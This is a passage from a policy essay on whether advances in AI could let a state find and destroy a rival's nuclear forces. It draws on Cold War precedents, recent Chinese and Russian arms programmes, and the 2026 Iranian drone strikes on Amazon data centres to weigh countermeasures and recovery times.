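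This objection is strong against the whole plan but weaker against its parts. An attacker could test its submarine tracking in peacetime by sending an aircraft or another submarine to check the predicted positions, and it could test its interceptors against practice missiles. Over several years, it might become justifiably confident about each task. But it could not test how the defender's crews and commanders would react to the real attack, or discover a decoy that the defender had never used, and extra weapons cannot fix these shared causes of failure.

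Fearon also argues that randomness limits what any AI can predict. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can foresee the result before the order goes out, however intelligent it is. A launcher crew could choose its route in the same way. Software could then no longer predict the launcher's next hiding place from the crew's habits, but a satellite with a constant view of the launcher could still track it.

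Edward Geist, co-author of the 2018 RAND paper, goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon's summary, the book argues that combining data from many sensors well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers. Even with only ten identical trucks in three satellite pictures, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the trucks across the pictures. No known method solves every problem of this kind both quickly and exactly.

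The attacker's software might still work. Most of the 13 trillion combinations would require a truck to travel impossibly fast, so a program could rule them out and make a good guess about the rest. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Lack of information is a more serious obstacle than lack of computing power, because faster computation cannot distinguish a decoy from a launcher if the two look the same to every sensor.

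AI could also produce better decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective and helping deterrence hold. This seems right where the defender can control what the sensors detect, as with a fake launcher on its own territory, but less convincing for a noisy submarine in a narrow strait.

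Lalwani doubts a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Such caution is sensible, but it may weaken as leaders get used to AI being right about other things. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike would be unlikely even if it became more likely to succeed, because few leaders would see enough to gain from it. He considers mutual fear in an intense crisis more dangerous.

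These arguments do more to explain why the leading state would not attack than to reassure the lagging state, which does not know what its rival's simulations predict or how much that rival's leaders trust them.

### Keeping up without matching the rival's AI

A lagging state can keep its deterrent without equally good AI if it makes sure that enough of its weapons would survive and reach their targets. The table lists its main options. The time for roofing over roads is Pimpale's estimate, and the other times are rough guesses.

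| Measure | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep more submarines and launchers on patrol | Days to months | Wears out crews and equipment |
| Roof over remote roads | Weeks to months | Limits where launchers can go |
| Build decoys | Months | They have to mislead several sensors at once |
| Isolate command computers from other networks | Months to years | Some orders still have to travel by radio |
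| Build more missiles and warheads | Years | The rival can build more interceptors |
| Develop other means of delivery | Years | Hard to control safely |
| Build more submarines | A decade or more | The same sensors may find them |

The most familiar response is to build more missiles, as the Soviet Union did in reaction to American plans for missile defence. This works well at first, because nuclear missiles are an old technology that a state can produce without advanced AI. Pimpale objects that the leading state would eventually build interceptors more cheaply than its rival could build missiles. The cost figures above suggest that this would happen only if AI greatly reduced production costs as well as design costs.

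Submarines are safer in bastions, although they have less room to hide there. Fearon reports Andrew Lim's suggestion that states could put missile submarines in lakes, where no enemy ship could follow. He names Lake Superior, Lake Baikal in Russia and Lake Qinghai in China.

Lakes differ in how well they would protect missile submarines. Baikal covers about 31,700 square kilometres and is more than 1,600 metres deep. If a nuclear warhead destroyed any submarine within 3 km, an attacker would need about 1,100 warheads to bombard the whole lake. Qinghai covers only about 4,400 square kilometres and is only about 30 metres deep, and around 160 warheads would be enough to bombard it. Neither lake has a route to the sea that a missile submarine could use, so the state would have to build or assemble the submarines on the shore, which would take many years and be easy to see.

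Command systems are a harder case. Fearon recommends rigorously isolating them from outside networks, and using both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes for messages that must go by radio. AI has since become much better at mathematics and at finding software flaws, so any particular form of encryption is less certain to last. The printed tables are safer because, if the sender and receiver use each code only once and nobody steals the tables, no codebreaker can read the messages, however capable it is. An enemy could still jam the radio signal, but submarine crews with sealed orders might retaliate anyway.

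Finally, a state could deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could approach a coastal city. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, or hide weapons on the seabed. Pimpale dismisses Poseidon because sonar near important ports could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could destroy it. But the leading state would have to defend every port against drones and every border against smugglers, which is very different from missile defense, and it would need missile defense too. All these measures are dangerous, but because of them, a perfect missile shield would not by itself end nuclear deterrence.

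### Does a deterrent only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that countermeasures will not be enough in the long run. A nuclear deterrent gives a state time, but the state needs comparable AI to use that time well. Without it, the rival's technology and industry will keep improving until the deterrent is obsolete.

The essay reaches different verdicts for different states. It argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep responding. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that Russia will slowly decline into irrelevance. It describes the smaller nuclear powers as much easier to disarm, since they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

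The argument about Russia conflates losing wealth and influence with losing a nuclear deterrent. A poor state with little influence can still deter invasion with nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is minuscule next to those of the United States, China and South Korea. None of these countries can safely invade it, and American pressure has not stopped its nuclear programme. Economic decline might eventually bring down a nuclear-armed government, as the essay says happened to the Soviet Union, but that would not be a disarming strike.

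The essay also underrates what a state can do with freely available AI models. Pimpale assumed that Russia would have to rely on such models and that they would be several years behind the best. At the end of 2026, the strongest of them, which are Chinese, were only months behind. Russia could use them to plan decoy movements or look for flaws in its own command software without anyone's permission. They would help Russia less if the leading countries stopped releasing such models or started to improve their own much faster.

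The essay is more persuasive about small arsenals. An attacker who destroyed 95% of North Korea's estimated 60 warheads would have about three left to intercept. Even today's American interceptors might stop those three, if they worked as well in war as Pimpale's figure implies. A moderate improvement in tracking could therefore threaten North Korea's deterrent more than 100,000 interceptors in space would threaten Russia's.

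### Which side would finish first?

Winter-Levy argues that everything depends on two speeds: how fast the leading state turns better AI into a military advantage, and how fast its rival adapts. If the first is faster, a window of vulnerability opens. Its length is roughly:

window = time before the rival notices + time to build the countermeasure − time to build the threat

All times are measured in years from when the leading state starts work, and a result of zero or less means no window opens. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

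| Threat and countermeasure | Time to notice | Time to build countermeasure | Time to build threat | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit, countered with more missiles | 1 | 3 | 4 | None |
| Sensors across an ocean, countered with decoys | 2 | 1 | 5 | None |
| Sensors across an ocean, countered with new submarines | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 years |
| Better software for existing satellites, countered with roofed roads | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 years |

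Large construction projects give the rival time to respond. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to develop a disarming capability. The Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. In that time, a rival could build many missiles or prepare to attack the system's satellites.

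New software is more dangerous because it may give no warning. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could suddenly get much more from intelligence it already collects, and other states might not know. In the last row of the table, almost all of the window is the two years before the defender notices. A defender that built its roofs as a precaution would close the window completely.

The threats that are hardest for a defender to notice are mostly the ones it can counter fastest. Better software could find launchers in images that existing satellites already take, but the defender could hide them under roofs or add decoys within weeks or months. Finding quiet submarines in the open ocean would take a huge number of new sensors, which the defender would probably notice. If those sensors worked and decoys failed against them, the defender could not build a new kind of submarine in time.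 It would have to rely on nuclear weapons based elsewhere, which the United Kingdom does not have.

Pimpale replies that the leading state would work out how to defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next one. That is plausible when both sides are only changing software, but an attacker that needs new hardware may take years to build and deploy it, even if it can design it in a day. Covered roads, for example, would force the attacker to build and launch a new type of satellite, while the defender would then only have to seal the covers.

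Even very fast progress in AI would not remove every delay. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to acquire new technology much faster than they can test it, train people to use it and rewrite their plans. The defender would face delays too. A government could roof over its roads in weeks, but it might spend years arguing about whether the danger was real.

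## What have states done when they feared losing their second strike?

Governments have feared losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack several times since 1949. The danger was usually years away, and sometimes it proved imaginary. They responded by building more weapons, hiding the ones they had, or keeping them readier to fire. No nuclear-armed government has yet started a war to protect its ability to retaliate, though some of these precautions were themselves dangerous.

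### The United States, 1949–54

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but the United States was still far ahead. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets, while Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way flights. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would eventually have enough bombs to cripple the United States, including its bomber bases, in a surprise attack. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called his study of these years *A "Wasting Asset"* because officials expected the American lead to lose its value.

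In early 1950, Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that drafted NSC-68, a secret paper on national strategy. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he already thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn.

NSC-68 compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and rearming quickly. War was a serious option. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread in early American planning, but that leaders often spoke of it cryptically because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. When the secretary of the navy openly proposed a war for peace in August 1950, the government disowned his remarks. A military study had also raised practical doubts in May 1949, concluding that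 atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

The idea of preventive war persisted after President Truman left office. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might one day have to ask whether it owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

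The United States rearmed, and by 1954 it had about 1,700 bombs. Trachtenberg found that American officials took fewer risks early in the Korean War because they thought their country was too weak for a wider conflict, and took more risks once rearmament had begun to strengthen it.

American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, which is probably the best historical evidence against the idea that states go to war when they expect to lose a military advantage. They had a large nuclear lead, expected to lose it by a particular date, and faced an enemy that could barely strike the United States. But war would still have been damaging, because the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

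### The American "window of vulnerability"

In 1976 Nitze raised a similar alarm, this time about missiles in silos. The Soviet Union was putting several separately aimed warheads on each of its large land-based missiles. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) describes how American analysts came to assume that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of US land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own 1,400.

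American submarines and bombers would have survived such an attack and could have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy. The alarmed experts replied that only land-based missiles could hit Soviet silos. A president who had lost those missiles could retaliate only against cities, and might not dare to, because the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return.

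Americans who feared a Soviet attack on their missile silos expected the danger to begin in the early 1980s and end in the mid to late 1980s, when new American missiles would arrive. The government developed the MX missile and a more accurate submarine missile, the Trident II. It also considered moving the MX among many shelters and negotiated limits on Soviet missiles. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, found that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in existing silos, the same kind that had been thought vulnerable, and the United States eventually put 50 there.

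Podvig used Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War to check whether the window had ever existed. The answer depended largely on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which is measured by the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads land. American intelligence estimated that radius at 220–280 metres for the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, but Soviet flight tests showed about 400 metres.

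A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within r metres, and half of all warheads land within a distance A, then its chance of destroying the silo is:

1 − 0.5^((r/A)²)

The table assumes that r is 300 metres, that every missile works, and that the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos.

| Accuracy (A) | Chance for one warhead | Chance for two | Silos left |
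|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres (American estimate) | 63% | 86% | About 140 |
| 400 metres (Soviet tests) | 32% | 54% | About 460 |

An error of 150 metres cuts the number of surviving silos by more than two-thirds. Podvig's more detailed estimate is that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence thought it had ten years earlier. A government trying to estimate how well a rival's software can find its submarines would depend just as heavily on numbers it could not check.

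American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, which they thought could survive a blast pressure of at least 5,000 pounds per square inch. In 1979 the strongest could survive 1,500, and two in five could survive no more than 150. Soviet leaders had better reason than American leaders to worry about a first strike. Podvig calculates that an American first strike would have left about 300 of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles able to retaliate, and that this number then fell as American missiles improved.

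### The Soviet Union in the late Cold War

Soviet leaders had worried about losing their second strike since at least the 1960s, when the United States had much stronger nuclear forces and could probably have built better missile defences too. *Red Glare* (Long, 2018) argues that they preferred a world without missile defences to a race they might lose. They got what they wanted in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited such defences on both sides.

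The United States kept improving its sensors despite that treaty and the accompanying limits on missile numbers. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argue that it had important successes in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. They describe seabed and towed sonar arrays and the interception of Soviet radio signals. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) calls the work well documented but expects critics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green have shown that the United States tried hard to track these forces and often succeeded, but not that it could have destroyed every submarine on the same day.

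Soviet leaders knew about some of these successes. John Walker, an American naval officer, and his accomplices sold them naval secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, concluded that Soviet leaders had learned much from this spy ring about how well the US Navy tracked their submarines. Normally only 15–18% of Soviet missile submarines were on patrol or on the way there. Soviet bombers would have needed hours or days to get ready.

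Long reports Soviet calculations that by the mid-1990s, Soviet retaliation after an American first strike might hit only 100 targets in the United States. A modestly effective missile defence could halve that number, and a very good one could cut it to fewer than ten. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to build such a defence.

Soviet leaders also feared what the United States could demand without attacking. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB (the Soviet security service) and later Soviet leader, told his East German counterpart in 1981 that the Americans were not willing to start a war but wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". Fearon's declining state fights out of much the same fear.

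#### Did Soviet leaders consider striking first?

In the late 1970s the KGB built a computer model that scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. The model's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, preferred 70, and considered anything below 40 critical. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The advisory board's study, parts of which remain secret, mentions a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had ever made plans based on the model.

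The board also cited American simulations suggesting that Soviet forces caught by surprise could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. That would be about 1,500 warheads, enough to devastate the United States. But planners who judged their forces by whether they could hit a long list of military targets could still feel dangerously weak.

The model was part of a larger effort called RYAN, after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. From 1981 the KGB had its officers abroad look for signs that the West was preparing to strike. These included unusually full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

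Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and parts of the Soviet air force went on alert. The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a first strike, and mentioned a report that many Soviet officials had discussed a desperate pre-emptive attack. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used East European archives to argue the opposite. He found that RYAN was still a research project in 1983, that its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986, and that no available document shows leaders considering a pre-emptive strike during the exercise.

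The Soviet fear seems to have been real. CIA historians (1997) judged it genuine and linked it to the KGB's belief that the balance of power was turning against the Soviet Union. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, show that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff. In a 1992 interview, also held by the Archive, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces said he had firmly believed that the United States was willing and able to strike first.

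Miles agrees that Soviet leaders feared a future in which accurate American missiles would destroy most of their forces and missile defences would stop the rest. He disputes only that they expected an attack soon. Their long-term fear therefore seems to have been much like the one AI might now create, and on Miles's evidence they did not respond by planning an attack. They also had little to gain from one. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study which found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

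#### What the Soviet Union did instead

The Soviet Union spent heavily on making its forces harder to destroy. It strengthened silos and redesigned missile electronics to withstand radiation. In 1977 it began work on the Topol, a truck-mounted missile, and by 1990 it had deployed 288.

The Soviet Union also kept its missile submarines in bastions, as Russia still does, and built much quieter submarines. According to *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight*, published by the American research organisation CNA, its analysts worked out the bastion plan from Soviet writings, but the US Navy did not believe them until it intercepted Soviet communications. The navy then prepared to enter the bastions. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan’s Maritime Strategy*, write that American strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to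 put pressure on Soviet leaders in a crisis or early in a war.

Other Soviet measures made retaliation faster or more automatic. Before 1980 a submarine on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order, and by 1985 it could fire within 20 minutes. The Perimeter system relied on rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could broadcast launch orders. According to Podvig's figures, six were in place by 1984.

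The Soviet Union also eventually signed a new treaty, START, which reduced both sides' long-range nuclear forces in 1991. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the treaty reflected the American idea of a stable balance rather than the Soviet one. The Soviet Union felt it was falling behind, and it accepted American terms while its economy and political system were failing.

### China

China came closer than any other nuclear-armed state to suffering a disarming strike. In 1969, five years after its first nuclear test, it fought the Soviet Union on their border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders thought an attack might be weeks away. In October they left Beijing and put their forces on alert. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two governments began to negotiate.

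The danger from the United States lasted much longer. For years China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, and all of them needed fuelling before launch. China could have built far more, which would have eased the doubts Wu describes about its deterrent, but it mostly chose to hide the missiles it had. It dug tunnels, kept the size of its arsenal secret and slowly introduced mobile launchers. Its leaders apparently thought a rival would not risk even a few warheads getting through.

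China now seems to want more certainty that it could retaliate after a first strike. Its stockpile grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 in January 2026, and by early 2025 it had finished or nearly finished about 350 new silos. An attacker using two warheads per silo would need about 700 to destroy them all, even if some were empty. Better tracking would not reduce that number, so the silos insure against a rival learning to find China's mobile launchers.

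In a 2023 article drawing on Chinese-language writings, Henrik Stålhane Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan attribute much of the change to China's fear that the United States was becoming more able, and more willing, to use nuclear weapons first. Others think China wants great-power status, or wants to deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. The build-up fits all these motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each matters.

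### Russia's new weapons

Russia inherited the Soviet fear of missile defence, which revived when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. American defences were weak then and still are. Long argues that Russian leaders worry about what the United States might achieve over a long competition, so explaining the defences' present limits is unlikely to reassure them. Russian leaders also came to believe that a large volley of accurate conventional weapons could destroy much of their nuclear force.

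Russia had threatened for years to respond to American missile defences. In 2001 its defence minister spoke of reviving three Soviet programmes designed to counter such defences. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon underwater drone and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Neither would travel through space, where American interceptors are designed to hit incoming warheads. Similar ideas dated back to at least the 1980s, when the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov considered underwater missiles and a 1983 American intelligence assessment suggested that the Soviet Union might build nuclear-powered cruise missiles.

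These weapons have taken decades to develop. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* reports Putin's claim that Burevestnik flew more than 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in a recent test. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sarmat, a new heavy missile that Russia had planned to introduce in 2018, made its first known successful flight in four years in May 2026.

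Fear of missile defence is only part of the explanation. Kristensen and colleagues also mention prestige, a wish to equal the United States, and weak conventional forces. In *Russia's Exotic Nuclear Weapons and Implications for the United States and NATO*, Kroenig, Massa and Trotti (2020) caution that nobody can know Putin's reasons for certain.

Russia has also held back from one of the quickest ways to expand its deployed arsenal, which is to load more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. It has been free to do this since the New START treaty expired in February 2026, and the increase could be as much as 60%. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines' missiles months, and the land-based missiles possibly years. So far the Russian government has indicated that it will keep to the treaty's limits.

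### What governments now say about AI

Official statements about AI and nuclear weapons are mostly about who decides to launch. In November 2024, for example, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Governments have less reason to discuss whether AI could find their missiles, because admitting the danger would weaken their deterrent.

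In 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and gave new technological threats as one of its reasons, but it did not name AI. American officials mostly talk about tracking other states' forces rather than having their own tracked. They have confirmed that their satellites help to follow moving vehicles, and they describe their submarines as the most survivable part of their nuclear forces.

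China and Russia have complained openly about threats to their missiles. Their joint statement of May 2025 condemned Golden Dome and warned that it would encourage the development of ways to destroy missiles before launch. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he was speaking to students about technology in general. These statements show a fear of being disarmed and an interest in AI, but they do not directly connect the two.

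Government behaviour is also hard to interpret. Russia designed its new weapons before the current AI boom, so AI cannot be why it began developing them. China's silos would be useful if AI exposed its mobile launchers, but they would also be useful if older methods did. The United Kingdom and the United States are still building submarines they expect to use for decades, which suggests they do not expect AI to expose the submarines soon.

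The people who link AI to this fear most clearly are outside governments. Bracken has suggested that fear of AI-guided searches may be one reason for China's build-up. Warren (2025), in *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean*, writes that better sensors and precision weapons threaten states' nuclear forces. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that each side's fear of falling behind in AI is intensifying the arms race, but she calls her analysis conceptual and does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. These judgements may be right, but they are weak evidence of what leaders believe. There is much stronger evidence that Russian and Chinese leaders fear American technology in general.

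### How far the past is a guide

The record gives some support to the sceptics, because the superpowers responded to doubts about their second strike by building more weapons rather than attacking. Many theorists have argued that competition becomes pointless once both sides have large, secure arsenals. Green challenges that view in *The Revolution that Failed*, and H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a scholarly debate about the book, starts from the question of why the superpowers continued their arms race in the 1970s. They may have done so partly because they doubted their arsenals would stay secure. Green and Long argued in 2017 that Soviet leaders were not confident of keeping a second strike indefinitely.

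Past preventive strikes hit states without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In each case the attacker was stronger and wanted to keep a rival from getting the bomb. By contrast, a state falling behind in AI would have to attack a stronger rival that already had nuclear weapons.

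Five cases without an attack are still very little evidence. If each government had a 45% chance of attacking, independently of the others, there would still have been a one in 20 chance that none did. In fact, the cases are not independent, since they involve only three countries and some people, such as Nitze, appear in two of them.

Luck may also have played a part. The advisory board noted that the American officers in charge of Able Archer 83 did not respond when Soviet forces went on alert. According to the board, they acted on instinct because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be. CIA staff later called the Soviet air alert "abnormally high" in a memo published by the National Security Archive. If Miles is right, there was little danger of a Soviet attack anyway, but the officers did not know that.

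Building weapons can itself cause a crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and an American official had publicly boasted of US superiority the year before. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which would have narrowed the gap within months. This led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Historians disagree about how much narrowing the gap mattered to him compared with protecting Cuba.

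Past governments also had more time than a government facing AI might have. American officials in 1950 expected to lose their advantage in about four years, but they could respond by building more bombs, which they already knew how to do. Soviet planners in the early 1980s had ten years or more, which was enough time for the Topol missile to enter service eight years after development began. If AI allowed a rival to develop a disarming capability in two to five years, as Pimpale estimates, a missile that took as long as the Topol would enter service three to six years too late. The government would then have to rely on faster measures, such as putting submarines on higher alert or moving missiles closer to its rival, which have been among the most dangerous responses in the past.

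## Is losing AI capability to an attack different from falling behind in a race?

A state can also lose ground in AI because someone destroys its data centres, sabotages its models or cuts off its supply of chips. An attack that left its missiles, submarines, warning sensors and command systems untouched would still be much clearer evidence of hostility than a rival's faster progress. But the damage would usually last for months or a few years, which is short compared with the time it takes to change a nuclear balance. A state that a rival has outpaced would often have more reason to fear for its deterrent than the victim of such an attack, though less reason for anger.

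### The struck state and the outpaced state

| | Struck state | Outpaced state |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the loss | Minutes for a missile strike, months for hidden sabotage | Years |
| Evidence of hostile intent | Strong if it can identify the attacker | Weak, because the rival would want better AI anyway |
| Effect on its countermeasures | May lose useful AI tools, but is on its guard | Keeps its tools, but may not notice the threat |
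| Chance of recovery | Good, unless it has lost its chip supply | Poor, unless it can fix what made it slow |
| Domestic pressure to respond | High after a visible attack | Low, and mostly for more spending |

Levy thought that fast shifts in power were more dangerous than slow ones, and that leaders worried more about permanent shifts than temporary ones. An attack on data centres causes a fast but usually temporary shift, so on his view its speed would add to the danger while its short duration would reduce it. The attack changes the balance in AI much faster than the nuclear balance, since the rival would still have to build and deploy a way of finding hidden missiles.

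Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much the evidence of hostility could matter. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival plans to disarm it one day. It also thinks that a rival with such a plan would be four times as likely to bomb its data centres as a rival without one. After a bombing, the chance rises to:

(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 31%

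Faster progress in AI is much weaker evidence. If a rival with such a plan were only 1.2 times as likely to pull ahead as a rival without one, seeing it pull ahead would raise the chance that it has such a plan from 10% to about 12%.

This could affect the decision to fight. In the earlier example, where the future was worth ten times as much as the present, leaders who saw a 10% chance of losing everything would gain nothing from a war, even if it cost them nothing. If they saw a 31% chance, they would accept a war that cost them up to about 1. A nuclear war, which cost 50, would still not be worth it, but a limited attack might be.

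The government first has to know that it was attacked, and by whom. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, whereas hackers and saboteurs might stay hidden. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A state might therefore mistake sabotage for its own engineers' failure, or fall behind and blame its failures on sabotage that never happened.

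Secrecy also affects domestic pressure, because a government that discovers hidden sabotage can keep quiet about it but cannot hide a burning data centre. Assassinating AI researchers, which Mueller also lists as a possible method of attack, would probably anger the public more than damage to a building would.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A drone strike close to a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*, this may have been the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

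Iran was retaliating for a joint American and Israeli military campaign. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. According to an article from Georgia Tech, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March.

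The damage lasted longer than Amazon first expected. At the end of April, the company predicted that repairs would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail independently. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and overwhelmed the backup system. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

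Amazon probably had the money to rebuild faster, since it had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. But the region was still dangerous and most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, so it had little reason to hurry. A government that thought its survival depended on its data centres would try to rebuild much faster, though it might have to do so under attack.

The strikes did not threaten any nuclear balance, because Iran, Bahrain and the UAE have no nuclear weapons, and American missiles and submarines did not depend on the lost services. The strikes therefore provide evidence about damage and repair, but almost none about how a nuclear-armed state would react to losing its AI.

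### How long would the loss last?

Suppose that an attack leaves a state with a fraction f of its computing power, and that it needs R years to rebuild the rest. If progress in AI is proportional to computing power, the state loses about:

lost progress = (1 − f) × R

In the formula, none of the lost capacity returns until the end of the rebuilding period. If it returned at a steady rate, the state would lose half as much progress. The figures below are illustrative.

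| Attack | Computing power left | Years to rebuild | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 equal-sized campuses | 95% | 2 | About 5 weeks |
| Half of all data centres | 50% | 2 | 1 year |
| Almost all data centres | 10% | 3 | 2.7 years |
| Almost all, with further attacks during rebuilding | 10% | 10 | 9 years |

At the end of 2026, the strongest American models were some months ahead of the strongest Chinese ones. If the lead is six months, losing a year of progress would put the United States six months behind China. The same loss would put China 18 months behind the United States. An attack on the leading state therefore reduces its lead first, while an attack on the lagging state immediately widens the gap it already fears.

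#### Models and chips that survive

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A developer that keeps a copy elsewhere can lose a whole data centre without losing the model. Tampering is harder to undo, because if an insider secretly corrupts the weights, every later backup will contain the same fault.

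Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer further protection. Since the best of them are Chinese, the United States could fall back on them after an attack. China would be worse off, because an attack on its AI industry would hit the companies that make these models. It could keep using the models it already had, but it might have to rely on other countries for better ones.

Models are of little use without chips to run them. But running a model for one military task takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so a government could reserve the surviving chips for its armed forces and let civilian services degrade.

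The number of chips that survive an attack depends on how widely the state has spread them. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. But it warns that a country could come to depend on a few dozen enormous campuses. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the whole AI industry more resilient before an attack. Spreading out the data centres raises f in the formula, and keeping spare equipment lowers R.

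#### Losing the chip supply

An attack on chip plants would take effect more slowly. The chips already installed would keep running, but the state could not add more. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If two states began with equal computing power, and the rival's doubled every year while the struck state's stayed the same, the rival would have eight times as much after three years and about a thousand times as much after ten.

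This resembles falling behind in a race, and it is the most likely way for an attack to cause a lasting loss. But it would be hard to inflict on only one side. Taiwan is central to AI chip production, so destroying its plants would hurt American companies as well as any Chinese ones that rely on them.

#### Rebuilding underground

A state whose data centres have been attacked might want the new ones to be harder to destroy. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began to consider putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building underground takes three to five times as long and could bring the total cost of a leading AI project to several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary large data centre takes 18 months to build, an underground one would take four and a half to seven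 and a half years, so the state might do better to rebuild quickly above ground, on more sites.

### What the loss would do to the nuclear balance

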